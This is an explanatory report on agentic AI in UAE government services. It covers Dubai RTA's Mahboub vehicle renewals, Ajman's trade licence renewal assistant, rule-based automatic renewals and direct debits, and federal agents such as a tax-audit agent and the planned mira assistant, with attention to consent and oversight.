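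### A driver with an unpaid fine

Suppose a driver's registration expires next week and the car has an unpaid fine from the summer. Al Bayan's *"طرق دبي" تشارك في "جيتكس" بـ 13 مبادرة لتطوير التنقل بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Mahboub checks the transaction's requirements and accompanies the customer until it is complete. This and the October announcement are enough to reconstruct the conversation, though the exact order of the steps and the number of payments are guesses.

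| Stage | What Mahboub does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Activates the agents for fines and renewal | Open the chat and ask for the renewal |
| Identity | Requests verification through UAE PASS | Accept the request on their phone |
| Fine | Finds the unpaid fine on the car's record | Decide whether to pay it |
| Payment of the fine | Sends the amount to Dubai Sadad | Approve the payment |
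| Conditions | Checks what else the renewal requires | Deal with anything missing, such as an inspection |
| Renewal fee | Sends the fee to Dubai Sadad | Approve the payment, unless it was combined with the fine |
| Renewal | Renews the registration | Nothing |

Even in the easiest case, the driver has to ask, verify their identity and confirm the payment. The RTA's announcements mention no standing consent.

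The third row matters if the driver thinks the fine is a mistake. The RTA did not list objecting to a fine among the services it named for the agentic version. The driver would probably have to leave the chat and use the service for contesting violations that the authority added to its website in 2025. The renewal might then have to wait. A driver in a hurry may pay the fine instead, which a quick chat makes easier.

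An inspection also interrupts the process, as it would with AutoGov, but the RTA has made this step easier in a different way. Al Bayan reports that more than 30 mobile inspection units cover over 98% of Dubai and that an inspection takes 20 to 25 minutes. The inspectors record the result in the RTA's system, so Mahboub could in principle detect that the car had passed and continue. It is unclear whether the driver can order a mobile unit from the chat.

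An RTA vehicle transaction can take less than five minutes, according to WAM, thanks to the links with UAE PASS and Dubai Sadad. That is believable for a car that already meets every condition, but if the car needs an inspection, the whole process takes at least four times as long, not counting the wait for the inspectors.

Mahboub is also little help to drivers who forget to renew their registration. By the start of November 2026, Dubai Police had issued nearly 50,000 fines that year for driving with an expired registration, according to The National's *Dubai Police issue nearly 50,000 fines to drivers with expired registration* (2026). Some of those drivers may have been avoiding an old fine or a failed inspection, but others presumably forgot. Mahboub doesn't reach them because it waits for a message. The RTA's older Auto Renewal Subscription, which needs no AI, was meant for such renewals.

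### Whether the agentic version has opened

The new version was apparently not yet open to the public in October. According to Emarat Al Youm, the RTA had developed it in preparation for a public release. In the short English summary in its *Press Releases*, the RTA says only that it "has upgraded Mahboub".

The wording had changed to the present tense by 1 November. In its Arabic report on the strategy, WAM wrote that customers can complete the five licensing services in full through the app, the website and WhatsApp. Saseendran wrote more explicitly in *Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services* that the upgraded platform "already enables" customers to complete them. On 6 December Al Bayan also used the present tense for the version the RTA is taking to GITEX.

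The agentic version has therefore probably launched, most likely at the end of October or on 1 November. The RTA has not announced a date, and its list of press releases includes the upgrade and the strategy but no separate launch. This is odd, because the RTA also issues press releases about smaller matters such as pedestrian bridges and number plate auctions.

The November reports' statement that customers can "already" complete these services could also refer to the older Mahboub, which could take payments for fines and renew registrations. In that case, the RTA may still have been testing the joined-up conversation. Saseendran also wrote that Mahboub "is being transformed" into a platform that completes transactions, which suggests that the work was still in progress.

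By November the RTA had launched 11 finished AI products, according to WAM: five in planning and business development, five in vehicle licensing and one in managing the land beside roads. None was in customer service, which is a separate area in the strategy. The list doesn't make clear whether Mahboub was finished. The RTA may have counted it under vehicle licensing, since that is what the agents deal with so far, or may have left it out as unfinished.

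The agentic Mahboub launched either a few days before WAM published its October report or a few days after, so there was no time to build a record of how well it works. The RTA has published no usage figures for the new version, and the 800,000 transactions were handled by earlier versions. The older Mahboub was already running and performing tasks, but WAM's example was meant to show the newer one.

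### The AI strategy of November 2026

Mattar Al Tayer, the RTA's director general, launched the updated strategy on 1 November. It covers 41 areas of the authority's work, and the first two phases include 40 AI products. The RTA expects the strategy to add more than 300 million dirhams ($82 million) of value a year.

For Mahboub, the strategy aims to double the speed of services and raise the share of services delivered through the platform to 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. WAM does not specify whether this means a share of the number of services or of transactions, but the RTA almost certainly means the number of services. Ten percent of the 2025 transaction total would be about 63 million a year, nearly 80 times what Mahboub had completed between its launch and August 2025. Ten percent of the RTA's 105 digital services would be 10 or 11, about twice the five that the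 agentic version had in November. Even so, the RTA gave itself only two months to double the number of services and another year to reach about 50.

Al Tayer said in December that the RTA aims to use agentic AI in 50% of its operations and services by the end of 2027, under approved governance rules and the supervision of specialised teams, Al Bayan reported. This target is the RTA's own, though it resembles the federal one, which falls due a few months later. Other parts of Dubai's government are also adopting agents, and 93 were approved in November, according to Saseendran in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*.

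Other targets concern customers who need help from an employee. The RTA wants to process cases and complaints 20% to 30% faster, cut waiting times at its service centres by 14% to 16% and shorten the service itself by 15% to 20%. Neither WAM nor Saseendran gives the current times, so outsiders will find it hard to check the results. The targets may also conflict. If Mahboub takes over simple renewals, fewer people will queue at the centres, but those who still come will tend to have more complicated problems that take longer to solve.

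The RTA keeps employees involved in two other systems in the strategy. One deals with no-objection certificates, which companies need for work near the RTA's roads and other assets. AI guides the applicant, checks the documents in advance and gives engineering advice to the officials who decide. The RTA issues about 130,000 of these certificates a year and expects the system to make reviews three times as fast and save more than 700,000 days. That would save over five days per certificate, which suggests that a review now takes about eight days.

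The other system audits licensing documents. Saseendran reports that it reads them, looks for anomalies and recommends corrections. Until now the RTA has audited only samples, and it wants to cover every document in seven priority services, up to 21 times faster than before. Such a check becomes more useful as more renewals go through without a clerk, who can notice an error before the licence is issued, though an audit may find the error only afterwards.

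Driving licences are missing from the services that the RTA named for the agentic Mahboub in October 2026, although Al Khayat had listed their renewal among the chatbot's transactions in 2018. Renewing a licence can involve an eye test, traditionally done at an optician's. At GITEX the RTA is showing an eye test in its app that customers answer with hand gestures and software assesses. The authority has not announced plans to connect this test to Mahboub.

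## Ajman's trade licence renewals

On 23 July 2026 the government of Ajman, the smallest of the seven emirates, announced that it had used agentic AI to renew a trade licence. The system contacts the business before the licence expires, whereas Mahboub responds only when a driver messages it. The business still has to open an app and agree to the renewal, even though officials call this a "no-interface service".

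### The licence and the lease behind it

A trade licence permits a business to carry out particular activities, such as tailoring or selling food. In the emirate of Ajman, the Department of Economic Development (DED) issues them. Ajman DED lists five steps for getting a new licence online: the owner logs in with UAE PASS, reserves a trade name, registers the details of the activity, pays and receives the licence. The owner also gets a membership certificate and an establishment card, which companies in the UAE use to sponsor foreign employees' visas.

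A licence usually lasts a year. Renewal lets the department collect a fee and check that the business still meets the conditions. A business that misses the renewal date risks a fine and may have trouble with other procedures, such as renewing an employee's visa.

The lease matters because a licence is normally tied to an address, and a business whose lease has expired can no longer show that it is entitled to use the premises. Ajman's Municipality and Planning Department handles commercial leases, so a shopkeeper unable to renew a licence at DED could have to go to the municipality to renew the lease and then return to DED. The July announcement refers to cases in which the licence depends on the lease, which implies that there are exceptions, but it doesn't list them.

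DED had already let businesses renew by text message, according to the trade publication EC MEA. That would suit a business with no problems to fix first. The agentic version is more ambitious because it also deals with the lease, which another department handles.

It covers only DED's licences. Companies in Ajman's free zones, business districts with their own rules, deal with a separate authority.

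### From the notice to the renewed licence

The Arabic version of the announcement, which Al Bayan published, gives the fullest account of the service. A link in the expiry notice opens an AI assistant in AjmanOne, the emirate's single government app, and the customer completes the renewal there.

If the lease also needs renewing, the assistant directs the customer to that step, which the municipality handles. The service then returns to the licence renewal with DED, so the customer does not have to work out which department comes next.

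The announcement doesn't specify how far ahead the notice goes out, whether it arrives by text message, email or in the app, or whether the system repeats it if nobody responds. These details matter because the service's main advantage is reaching people who have forgotten to renew, and a notice sent to a former manager's phone won't reach them.

It is also unclear whether the assistant renews the lease itself or opens the municipality's own service and waits for the customer to finish. In the Arabic text, the customer is "directed" to the step, which sounds more like the second. Al Bayan reported that the two departments also presented lease renewal and licence renewal as separate projects at the AI World Abu Dhabi exhibition in October. Even so, a working link between them would save the customer a lot of trouble.

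### A tailor with two expired documents in prospect

For example, a tailor's shop in Ajman might have a lease that ended on 20 November and a licence that expires on 10 December. The notice arrives in late November. The owner follows the link and agrees to start the renewal, and the assistant finds that the lease has lapsed. The owner must first renew the lease with the municipality. Once the new lease is in the records, the assistant resumes the licence renewal, and DED renews the licence before 10 December.

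The process could go quickly if the landlord is willing to continue on the same terms. The announcement doesn't mention landlords, but a lease renewal presumably needs their agreement. In August the municipality launched a service for cancelling digital contracts, and a cancellation takes effect once both parties agree, according to Emarat Al Youm's *بلدية عجمان تطلق خدمة موحدة لإلغاء العقود الرقمية بتصفير بيروقراطي 100%* (2026).

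If the landlord wants a higher rent, the tailor has to negotiate outside the app while the licence gets closer to expiring. If the landlord wants the shop back, the tailor can't renew the lease and needs new premises, and probably a change to the licence as well. In either case, an AI assistant can find the right form in seconds, but the tailor still needs a landlord to sign a lease.

If the lease had been due to end on 20 December, it would still have been valid on the day the licence expired. The announcement doesn't specify whether DED would accept a lease with ten days left or ask the tailor to renew it first. Early notice would help in either case, since a week is a short time to agree on a rent.

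### What "no-interface" means

The Arabic label translates literally as "services without an interface", and the English version of the announcement uses "headless". The Department of Digital Ajman, which developed the system, explained that it wants to build each service once and run it through any digital channel, including future ones. The labels therefore don't mean that the customer sees nothing.

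In a headless design, one central system checks the records, applies the rules and works out the fee, whether people use the website, the app or the phone line. When a fee changes, staff update it in one place. In older government websites, programmers often built the form and the rules behind it together. If the government then adds a phone app, they have to rebuild much of the service, and the two versions can become inconsistent.

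This design also suits AI agents because they can send requests straight to the central system, which is more reliable than filling in a web page designed for people. Customers still need a way to talk to the agent, and the only one named in July for licence renewals was the chat in AjmanOne.

Some press reports made the service sound more independent than that. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) called the transaction "fully automated", although it also says that the system requests approval and guides customers through the lease. Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI* reported that the system renews licences "before businesses submit an application". That may be true if the chat has replaced the application form, but a reader could easily conclude that renewal requires nothing from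 the customer.

Officials have added to the confusion by using the label in two ways. In July, Digital Ajman explained it in terms of channels. At the October exhibition, according to Al Bayan, the presentation was about AI assistants that complete procedures for customers, who don't have to move between platforms or look up the steps. A service can have either feature without the other. For example, the old text-message renewal needed no app or website, but it didn't involve an assistant.

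### Who approves the renewal

The system asks the customer for approval before it coordinates the departments and the government starts processing the renewal. In the Arabic text, the customer also remains the decision-maker "at every main step", a line missing from the English version that Aletihad published.

Taken literally, this rules out standing consent. The tailor would have to agree again next year, and to the lease and the licence separately. But the announcement doesn't define a main step. Payment is the obvious one, but the text doesn't mention fees, so it is unclear whether the customer confirms each payment, pays for both renewals together or pays somewhere else.

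It doesn't specify who can agree on behalf of a business either. A sole trader can decide alone, but in a company with three partners, one might want to close the shop while another taps "renew". Many businesses in the UAE also leave government paperwork to an employee or an outside agent, who may not have the authority to commit the company to another year's rent.

The role of government employees is even less clear. Digital Ajman listed human oversight "where required" among the things that agentic services depend on, along with good data, secure connections between systems and continuous monitoring. This general principle could mean that a DED employee approves every renewal, that employees see only the doubtful ones, or that they step in when something breaks.

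The municipality said its contract cancellations go through without attached documents and without waiting for employees to review or approve them, Emarat Al Youm reported. The July announcement does not say the same about licences. DED may still require official approval, or the announcement may have left out that it no longer does.

A licence might need more checking than a contract cancellation. Software can easily confirm that both parties have agreed to end a contract, but a licence may also depend on other conditions, and some activities, such as running a clinic, need permission from another authority. It would be sensible to approve simple renewals automatically and send the rest to an employee, but DED hasn't announced how it separates the two.

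### Rules that followed the first renewal

The crown prince of Ajman, Sheikh Ammar bin Humaid Al Nuaimi, presented the service as part of the Ajman AI Programme and promised a clear framework for governance, accountability and data protection. Much of that framework did not yet exist. When the programme entered its execution phase on 5 August, 13 days after the announcement, its officials were still preparing the operating rules, according to Al Bayan.

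Those rules are meant to set out how the government approves AI projects, how it ranks their risks and which AI models departments may use. The programme has two committees, one to help departments adopt AI and one for governance, and each department appoints a coordinator. Officials also planned a full inventory of the AI already in use. The structure is reasonable, and the inventory is an especially useful start because a committee cannot supervise systems it doesn't know about. However, Ajman processed its first agentic renewal before it had common rules for judging the risk of such services.

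The programme's leader, Sheikh Humaid bin Ammar Al Nuaimi, approved a "conceptual reference" in late September, which Aletihad described as an effort to unify AI terms across the government. The July announcement had translated "agentic AI" with *wakeel* (agent or authorised representative), but by December official texts were using *musa'id* (assistant). Unlike an authorised representative, an assistant usually can't commit someone to a contract, so the choice of word may affect what customers think they are agreeing to.

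Neither the reference nor the August plan, as reported, sets out who must approve a renewal, which decisions an agent may take alone, what records it must keep or how a business can challenge a mistake. The operating rules may cover these points, but Ajman does not appear to have published them.

### One completed renewal

The announcement reported only one result, the first completed transaction. It didn't include the business's name or how long the renewal took, and it is unclear whether the lease step was needed. One success shows that the departments' systems can work together, but it is very little evidence of how the service handles lapsed leases, wrong phone numbers or hundreds of customers in the same week.

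No later figures on volume, time saved or errors seem to have been published. The October exhibition publicised the service but didn't provide any. Outsiders also can't estimate the service's share of all renewals. *Ajman Sees 37% Rise In New Licences In H1 2025* (Jamshaid, 2025) reports that renewed licences grew by 8% in a year but doesn't give the total. That growth came a year before the AI service, so it isn't evidence that the service works, though it suggests that the workload is increasing.

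The municipality has given more detail about other AI projects. Al Bayan's *راشد بن حميد يثمّن تنفيذ 27 مبادرة للذكاء الاصطناعي في بلدية عجمان* (2026) reports that one would cut some planning approvals from 21 days to three, and another would cut a type of mapping study from 17 working days to four. A third would issue certificates of land levels immediately instead of in a day. At the meeting the article covers, the department's chairman told managers to finish carrying out the projects, so at least some of these savings are probably still expectations. Even an expected figure for licence renewals would be useful, because outsiders could later compare it with the result.

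Ajman claims the first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI in the UAE, which is narrow enough to be plausible. Fast Company Middle East reported it more broadly as the first use of agentic AI for customer transactions by any UAE government. That version is questionable because Abu Dhabi had launched AutoGov nine months earlier, and Abu Dhabi officials describe AutoGov as agentic too.

### Certificates of origin and Amna

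Other agentic services have followed in Ajman. In October the emirate's chamber of commerce launched one for certificates of origin, which show customs officers where goods were made. Emarat Al Youm reported that an AI agent completes the application, and that the chamber expects faster procedures and more accurate data. An exporter may need these certificates many times a year, so the service could build a track record much sooner than licence renewal, which each shop uses annually.

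The free zones authority exhibited OneClick, a system for setting up companies and issuing instant licences. The July service, by contrast, is for businesses that already have a licence.

The largest addition is Amna, an assistant that submits requests for government services on the customer's behalf. The crown prince launched it on 7 December 2026. It starts with 14 services of the Municipality and Planning Department, and Al Bayan reported that customers would be able to use it in AjmanOne's chat section within a few days. The programme aims for 100 AI initiatives, but it is unclear whether Amna's 14 services would count as one initiative or 14.

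Digital Ajman hasn't explained how Amna relates to the assistant that handles licence renewals. Both are in the same app, but the launch announcement doesn't mention licences, which DED handles. The announcement doesn't name the 14 municipality services either, so lease renewal could be one of them. If it is, the tailor might be able to renew the lease through Amna before the licence notice arrives.

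Customers will soon be able to speak to Amna by calling the government's contact centre. This would put the no-interface idea into practice by offering the same services by chat and by phone. Approval is harder to design for phone calls because callers can only hear the fee and terms before agreeing, while app users can read them. The government has not yet explained how Amna will verify callers' identities or record their consent.

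## Automatic renewals and payments that do not need AI

Several UAE services cut paperwork before AI agents arrived, for example by letting businesses renew a trade licence by text message. Some went further and didn't need a new request each time. From 2018, drivers in Dubai could enrol a car once and have the RTA's computers renew its registration. Some households have paid their electricity bills by direct debit since 2010. These services needed only fixed rules, so they show how much of a recurring task a computer could already handle and how much was left for an agent to improve.

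### Enrolling a car with the RTA

The RTA called its service Auto Renewal Subscription. Emirates 24|7 had reported in 2015 on a "smart renewal" service for company fleets, and in 2018 the RTA offered automatic renewal to private owners too.

RTA's *Auto Renewal Subscription* (2018), a user manual, lists 14 steps for the owner. Most are for logging in, finding the right page and choosing how to receive the registration card. The owner makes the important choices on one form, which asks for an email address, the most that the system may pay in fines before it renews the registration, and how many days before the expiry date the renewal should start (up to 90).

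The car must have valid insurance and a completed inspection. The owner also needs an account with the RTA's electronic wallet, or eWallet, which pays the fees. Owners can't enrol a car whose registration has expired.

The service covered only light vehicles and cost nothing beyond the usual renewal fee, which was then 350 dirhams ($95), according to Gulf News' *Now, have your vehicle registered automatically*. Someone with several cars could renew one of them without first paying the fines on the others.

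The owner gives standing consent to pay the renewal fee plus fines up to a stated limit, from a wallet that holds only what they have put into it. These terms are more specific than anything DGE has published about AutoGov.

### When the registration falls due

Suppose a registration expires on 31 March, and the owner chose a limit of 500 dirhams and a start 30 days before expiry. On 1 March the system checks the insurance, the inspection, the fines and the wallet. If the car has a fine of 300 dirhams, the wallet must hold 650 dirhams to cover the fine and the renewal fee at its 2018 rate. If everything is in order, the system pays and renews the registration without the owner having to do anything that day.

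Fines of 600 dirhams would exceed the limit. The manual doesn't cover that case, but the obvious response is to stop and email the owner, who would then have to resolve the problem. A wallet with too little money would presumably have the same result.

The manual makes the inspection a condition of enrolling, while Gulf News reported that owners of older cars could sign up and that the renewal would go through once the car passed its test. An inspection certificate is valid for 30 days, according to RTA's *Our Service Groups*, a list of its current services, so a test done at enrolment can't count towards the next year's renewal, and the owner of an older car needs a new one every year.

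Gulf News called the service particularly handy for cars less than three years old because they don't need the annual test. Subscribers with older cars don't have to fill in an online form, but they still need to get the car inspected. The manual has no step for buying insurance, so owners apparently had to renew their policies separately.

### Whether the RTA still offers it

The RTA has probably withdrawn the subscription or merged it into ordinary renewal, but it doesn't seem to have announced either. The manual was still on its website in November 2025, but this is weak evidence that the subscription still exists, since old manuals often stay online after a service has closed.

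*Vehicle Registration*, the Dubai government's renewal guide on Dubai.ae, describes only the ordinary procedure. The owner applies up to 150 days before expiry, the RTA checks the insurance and inspection, and the owner pays. The RTA's own list doesn't show the subscription, but it displays only the 17 most popular of 104 transactions. Dubai Media Office's announcement of the 2025 merger of vehicle licensing services gave several examples of changes but did not mention automatic renewal.

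The RTA doesn't appear to have published how many owners enrolled. Drivers in Dubai still let their registrations lapse, as police fines show. Some of them may never have heard of the subscription, or may have given up enrolling before the fourteenth step.

### Direct debits and toll top-ups

Utility bills are easier to automate than registrations because they require no inspection. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) began trialling direct debit in August 2010 and had signed up five banks by the following May. DEWA (2011) reported 668 transactions a day, or roughly 20,000 a month. That count may include payments that customers made one at a time through their bank's website, because DEWA used "direct debit" for both these and automatic payments.

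In 2012 the central bank introduced a national direct debit system. It suits regular bills, whether the amount is fixed or varies, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *UAE Direct Debit System (UAEDDS)*. DEWA customers can now set up automatic monthly payments at about 20 banks.

The customer signs a mandate giving written standing consent to the payments. Standard Chartered's *Direct debit instruction FAQ* explains that the bank doesn't ask the customer to approve each deduction. It checks the instruction against the mandate, and the customer can see the payment afterwards in the account statement. This is convenient, but the bank could also pay an unusually large bill without asking the customer, such as a water bill ten times its normal size after a pipe bursts.

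DubaiNow, the Dubai government's app, offers some protection against that. According to DEWA, the customer chooses a payment date and a maximum amount, and the app pays only if the bill is no higher than the maximum. With a maximum of 800 dirhams, the app pays a bill of 790 but not one of 810, even if the customer wouldn't mind paying the extra 10.

Apple Pay and similar phone wallets don't work for these automatic payments because they support only single payments, according to Gulf News' *Never forget to pay your utility bills in Dubai*.

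In Abu Dhabi, the distribution company ADDC runs a direct debit service called Istimrar. Customers can also ask ADDC to work out their average monthly bill and deduct that amount every month for a year, which spreads the cost of the expensive months.

Automatic payments can depend on an account's balance instead of a date. Several banks top up a driver's account with Salik, Dubai's road toll system, whenever the balance falls below a set threshold, according to Gulf News' *Dubai motorists can recharge Salik accounts through banks*.

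### Alerts and renewals that need a reply

Some services described as automatic or proactive only remind people. Before AutoGov, TAMM sent alerts about overdue payments and expiring documents, according to the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi. An alert requires only a date and a way to reach the user. It carries little risk, because a wrong one wastes some time at worst, but it does nothing for a person who ignores it.

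Dubai's "Auto Renewal" of trade licences goes further, but the owner still has to request it by texting the licence number to 6969. The owner then receives a payment link and pays. The emirate renewed 6,464 licences this way in January 2021, according to Dubai Media Office's *6,464 licences auto renewed in January 2021, says Dubai Economy*. Owners had previously needed four visits and seven steps. The department also sends a reminder before the licence expires, according to Husain's *Dubai: Renew your trade licence online in 10 minutes*.

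Ajman's agentic renewal follows the same steps, with a notice before expiry and a reply from the owner, but Ajman's assistant also helps the business renew its lease. At the time of the 2021 figures, Dubai's text-message service did not need to check a lease, because an economic stimulus package let businesses renew commercial licences without a lease contract.

### The documents issued after a birth

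Mabrouk Ma Yak is a service that starts with the birth of an Emirati child. Parents use one procedure to get a birth certificate, a passport, an identity card, an entry in the family book (the official record of an Emirati family), health insurance and, optionally, a health card, according to the UAE Government's official guide, *Mabrouk Ma Yak*.

Ali reports in *UAE simplifies newborn registration with seamless, parent-friendly services* that the system starts the required processes automatically once someone registers the birth, and that more than 100 hospitals, clinics and other medical partners take part. According to the official guide, the parents still have to tell the hospital that they want the service, and the father must apply within three months. They then follow a link in a text message, enter the child's name, upload a photo and pay. In the version Ali describes, the hospital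 records the name and photo.

The birth therefore makes the family eligible and prompts the hospital to act, but the family still has to ask. Standing consent would make little sense here, since births rarely follow a schedule and nobody can approve a name in advance.

The service is more impressive for the number of organisations behind it. The guide, which doesn't mention AI, names eight, including the health ministry, the postal service and the federal identity authority (ICP). ICP's *Completion of the first transaction in the service of Mabrouk Ma Yak* (2019) reports that ICP and the health ministry had brought the service to Ajman by February 2019, when officials there completed their first transaction.

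### The rule behind them

Most of these services follow the same pattern. A date or an event starts a program, which checks a short list of conditions. If they all hold, the program takes a fixed action, and if one fails, it stops or tells somebody. For the RTA subscription, the rule would look roughly like this:

*If the chosen start date has come, the insurance and inspection are valid, the fines are within the limit and the wallet holds enough money, then pay and renew.*

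Standing consent lets the program act while the owner is asleep or on holiday. Without it, a program following the same rule can only prepare the transaction or send a reminder.

| Service | What starts it | Standing consent | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA subscription | A set number of days before expiry | Yes, with a limit on fines | Insures the car, has an older car tested, funds the wallet |
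| DubaiNow bill payment | A chosen date | Yes, with a limit on the bill | Pays any bill above the limit |
| Salik top-up | A low balance | Yes, with a set threshold | Keeps money in the bank |
| TAMM alert | An approaching expiry date or an overdue payment | No | Renews or pays |
| Dubai trade licence | A text from the owner, usually after a reminder | No | Texts the number and pays |
| Mabrouk Ma Yak | A birth, then the parents' request | No | Names the child, supplies a photo, pays |

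The advantage of a fixed rule over an agent is that people can predict what it will do. The owner who set a limit of 500 dirhams knows the system won't pay 501, and an auditor can test the rule with a few cases. An agent that weighs up the situation might make a better decision, but the owner would find it harder to know in advance what they had agreed to. The direct debit is probably better for an ordinary electricity bill.

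### What an agent could add

Agents should be most useful when a condition is not met. The RTA subscription can detect that fines of 600 dirhams exceed the limit, but the owner has to find out why. An agent could show that one of the fines is for a road the owner never uses, ask whether to contest it, and explain how long the renewal can wait. If the insurance has lapsed, it could collect quotes and resume the renewal after the owner picks one. A programmer could write a rule for each of these problems, but that becomes impractical when they combine, as when a car has a disputed fine, a lapsed policy and a new owner.

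An agent that understands ordinary language would help earlier, at enrolment. An owner could write "renew the white car every year, but not the van, because I'm selling it", and the agent could fill in the form. It would still have to ask for a limit on fines and repeat the number back, since a vague instruction such as "pay any small fines" could lead to a dispute. Mahboub's renewal conversation already uses ordinary language, but the driver has to start it each time.

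The case for agents is weaker for connecting departments. Mabrouk Ma Yak connects at least eight organisations with a fixed procedure, and the hard part was presumably getting them to share records and agree on the steps. An agent needs the same connections, but once they exist it can change the order of the steps more easily, which helps if one customer needs a new lease and the next needs a permit from another authority.

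### What an agent could not remove

Software cannot test a car's brakes from its registration record. *RTA's mobile vehicle inspection service*, in Emirates 24|7, describes how the RTA can send inspectors to the owner's home, but they still have to examine the car. The test also matters for safety. The National reported that when the Dubai police published figures on expired registrations, a senior traffic officer warned of the danger of cars that had missed their safety checks.

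Some renewals also need approval from another authority. Most trade licences in Dubai could be renewed by text message without outside approval, but taxi, limousine and car rental companies needed the RTA's consent, and some tour operators needed the tourism department's. An AI agent could request consent and follow up, but it could not grant consent unless the authority delegated that decision to it.

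Governments can remove such steps by changing the requirements, as Dubai did with the lease. From 1 January 2027, new cars in the UAE will have a two-year registration period, according to *UAE to introduce limit on number of cars one person can register* (Al Shouk, 2026). Their owners will not need to renew after the first year, whether or not they use an agent.

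## Federal AI agents and how progress towards the target is counted

Progress towards the Cabinet's target depends on the work of ministries and federal authorities. Since April 2026, they have launched four AI agents to help their own staff, told every federal body to pick something to convert, and announced a public assistant called mira that opens in March 2027. The government does not appear to have published how much of the 50% target it has reached.

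| Federal step | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support | 20 May | Launched, without published results |
| At least one service or process per federal body | June | Due around 8 September, number completed unknown |
| Workshop on AI in strategy and policy | August | Held |
| AI adviser to the Cabinet | 2 September | Launched |
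| mira, the public assistant | 23 November | Planned, with first services from March 2027 |
| FedAI, a shared platform for building agents | 25 November | Approved |
| 17 partners for FedAI | 27 November | Announced |

### From a target to a plan

On 18 May, the Cabinet required each ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head to do the work, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list of services for the first phase has four categories (citizens, residents, businesses and the general public), but the announcement does not name the services in them.

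Two days later Mohammad Al Gergawi, who leads the project, divided it into five tracks at a retreat for more than 400 officials. The tracks cover training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy, and public services. Aletihad reported separate 50% targets for public services and for internal operations, such as human resources and finance.

In June, officials from 50 federal entities attended a workshop that opened the implementation phase. Each entity had to choose at least one service or process and put it into operation within 90 days, according to *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI* by the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1. The 90 days ended around 8 September.

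TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*, published on 9 September, reports on a review of the project. The first phase had built up staff skills, surveyed the government's services, operations and tasks, and set priorities. The second phase covered the use of agentic AI. The report does not give the number of entities that had met the 90-day deadline. Some may well have met it, but it is odd that a review held almost exactly at the deadline produced no count.

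The August workshop was also mostly about planning. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials discussed how AI could help with policies, forecasts and performance measurement. The guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables". Officials also presented frameworks for classifying tasks, presumably to separate tasks an agent may do from those a person should do, but ANI, an Indian news agency, did not report the categories.

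In September the government launched an AI adviser for the Cabinet, which it expects to make decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Customers would not notice it directly.

### Four agents that help employees

The agents launched on 20 May all assist government staff. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a procurement agent that helps purchasing teams find suppliers and work faster, and a technical support agent that manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems. The "customer happiness" agent gives employees who serve the public quick access to information. The tax agent helps with audits.

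This makes them quite different from AutoGov, Mahboub and the Ajman renewals. A resident who phones a ministry still talks to an employee, who may now find the answer faster.

The customer service agent also fits poorly with the minister's definition of agentic AI. On the day of the launch, Al Gergawi said agentic AI goes well beyond retrieving information and carries out chains of tasks, Aletihad reported. The announcement describes an agent that mainly retrieves information, though it may also do things the announcement doesn't mention, such as filing a request after the call.

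The federal government has more agents than these four. Al Gergawi said his own ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants on a platform called GovAI. The federal total could be in the thousands if other ministries have similar numbers, but most of them could have none.

It is hard to tell how much work the four agents do. The National reported their launch and intended tasks, but the government does not appear to have published how many audits, purchases or enquiries they have handled.

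### The tax auditing agent

A mistake by the tax agent could leave a company with a bill it doesn't owe, so who checks its work matters more than it does for most agents. The government says the agent improves data verification and tax review, which should make audits faster, raise compliance and give better results. It has published little else about the agent. The launch text doesn't specify which taxes the agent covers, which records it can read or who uses it, though the user is almost certainly the Federal Tax Authority (FTA).

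On 30 April the FTA's chairman, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, told the authority to start preparing for the 50% target, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). The agent launched 20 days later, which left little time to build something new, so it probably grew out of earlier tools. In HiDubai Focus' *UAE Federal Tax Authority Harnesses AI to Overhaul Tax Services*, the authority's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, described using AI for data analysis, risk assessment and processing requests.

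Companies in the UAE work out their own tax and declare it in a return, which the FTA can check. Suppose a shop declares sales of 2 million dirhams, but its invoices add up to 2.3 million. A data verification agent could detect the gap and collect the relevant invoices for an auditor. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as cancelled orders, which the agent could miss if the cancellations were recorded in a different system.

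No official account names the person who signs off the agent's findings. But according to Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026), the FTA issues the tax assessment under Article 23 of the tax procedures law. The assessment is the formal decision on what a company owes, so a discrepancy the agent finds should have no legal effect until the FTA adopts it.

That makes the authority responsible, but it doesn't show that an auditor reads every finding. The FTA can also issue an assessment without an audit, using information it already has. An employee might study each case before approving it, or approve many cases quickly because the agent is usually right.

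The FTA normally gives a company ten business days' notice of an audit, and it needs its director-general's consent for an unannounced audit on suspicion of evasion, according to Fiscal Requirements, a tax compliance website. A company can also have a human tax agent or a lawyer represent it. These safeguards help a company challenge a finding once an audit is under way, but they would be less useful if the AI agent mainly determined which companies the FTA audits.

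### mira, due in March 2027

mira is the federal project that most resembles the emirates' services. Sheikh Mohammed unveiled it on 23 November as a personal assistant for citizens and residents. People will explain what they need in their own language, and mira will work out which government body is responsible, use information the government already holds and prepare the documents, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*.

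The first services will cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The government plans to make all UAE government services available through mira in phases by the end of 2027. Nobody can use mira yet, although the headline uses the word "launches".

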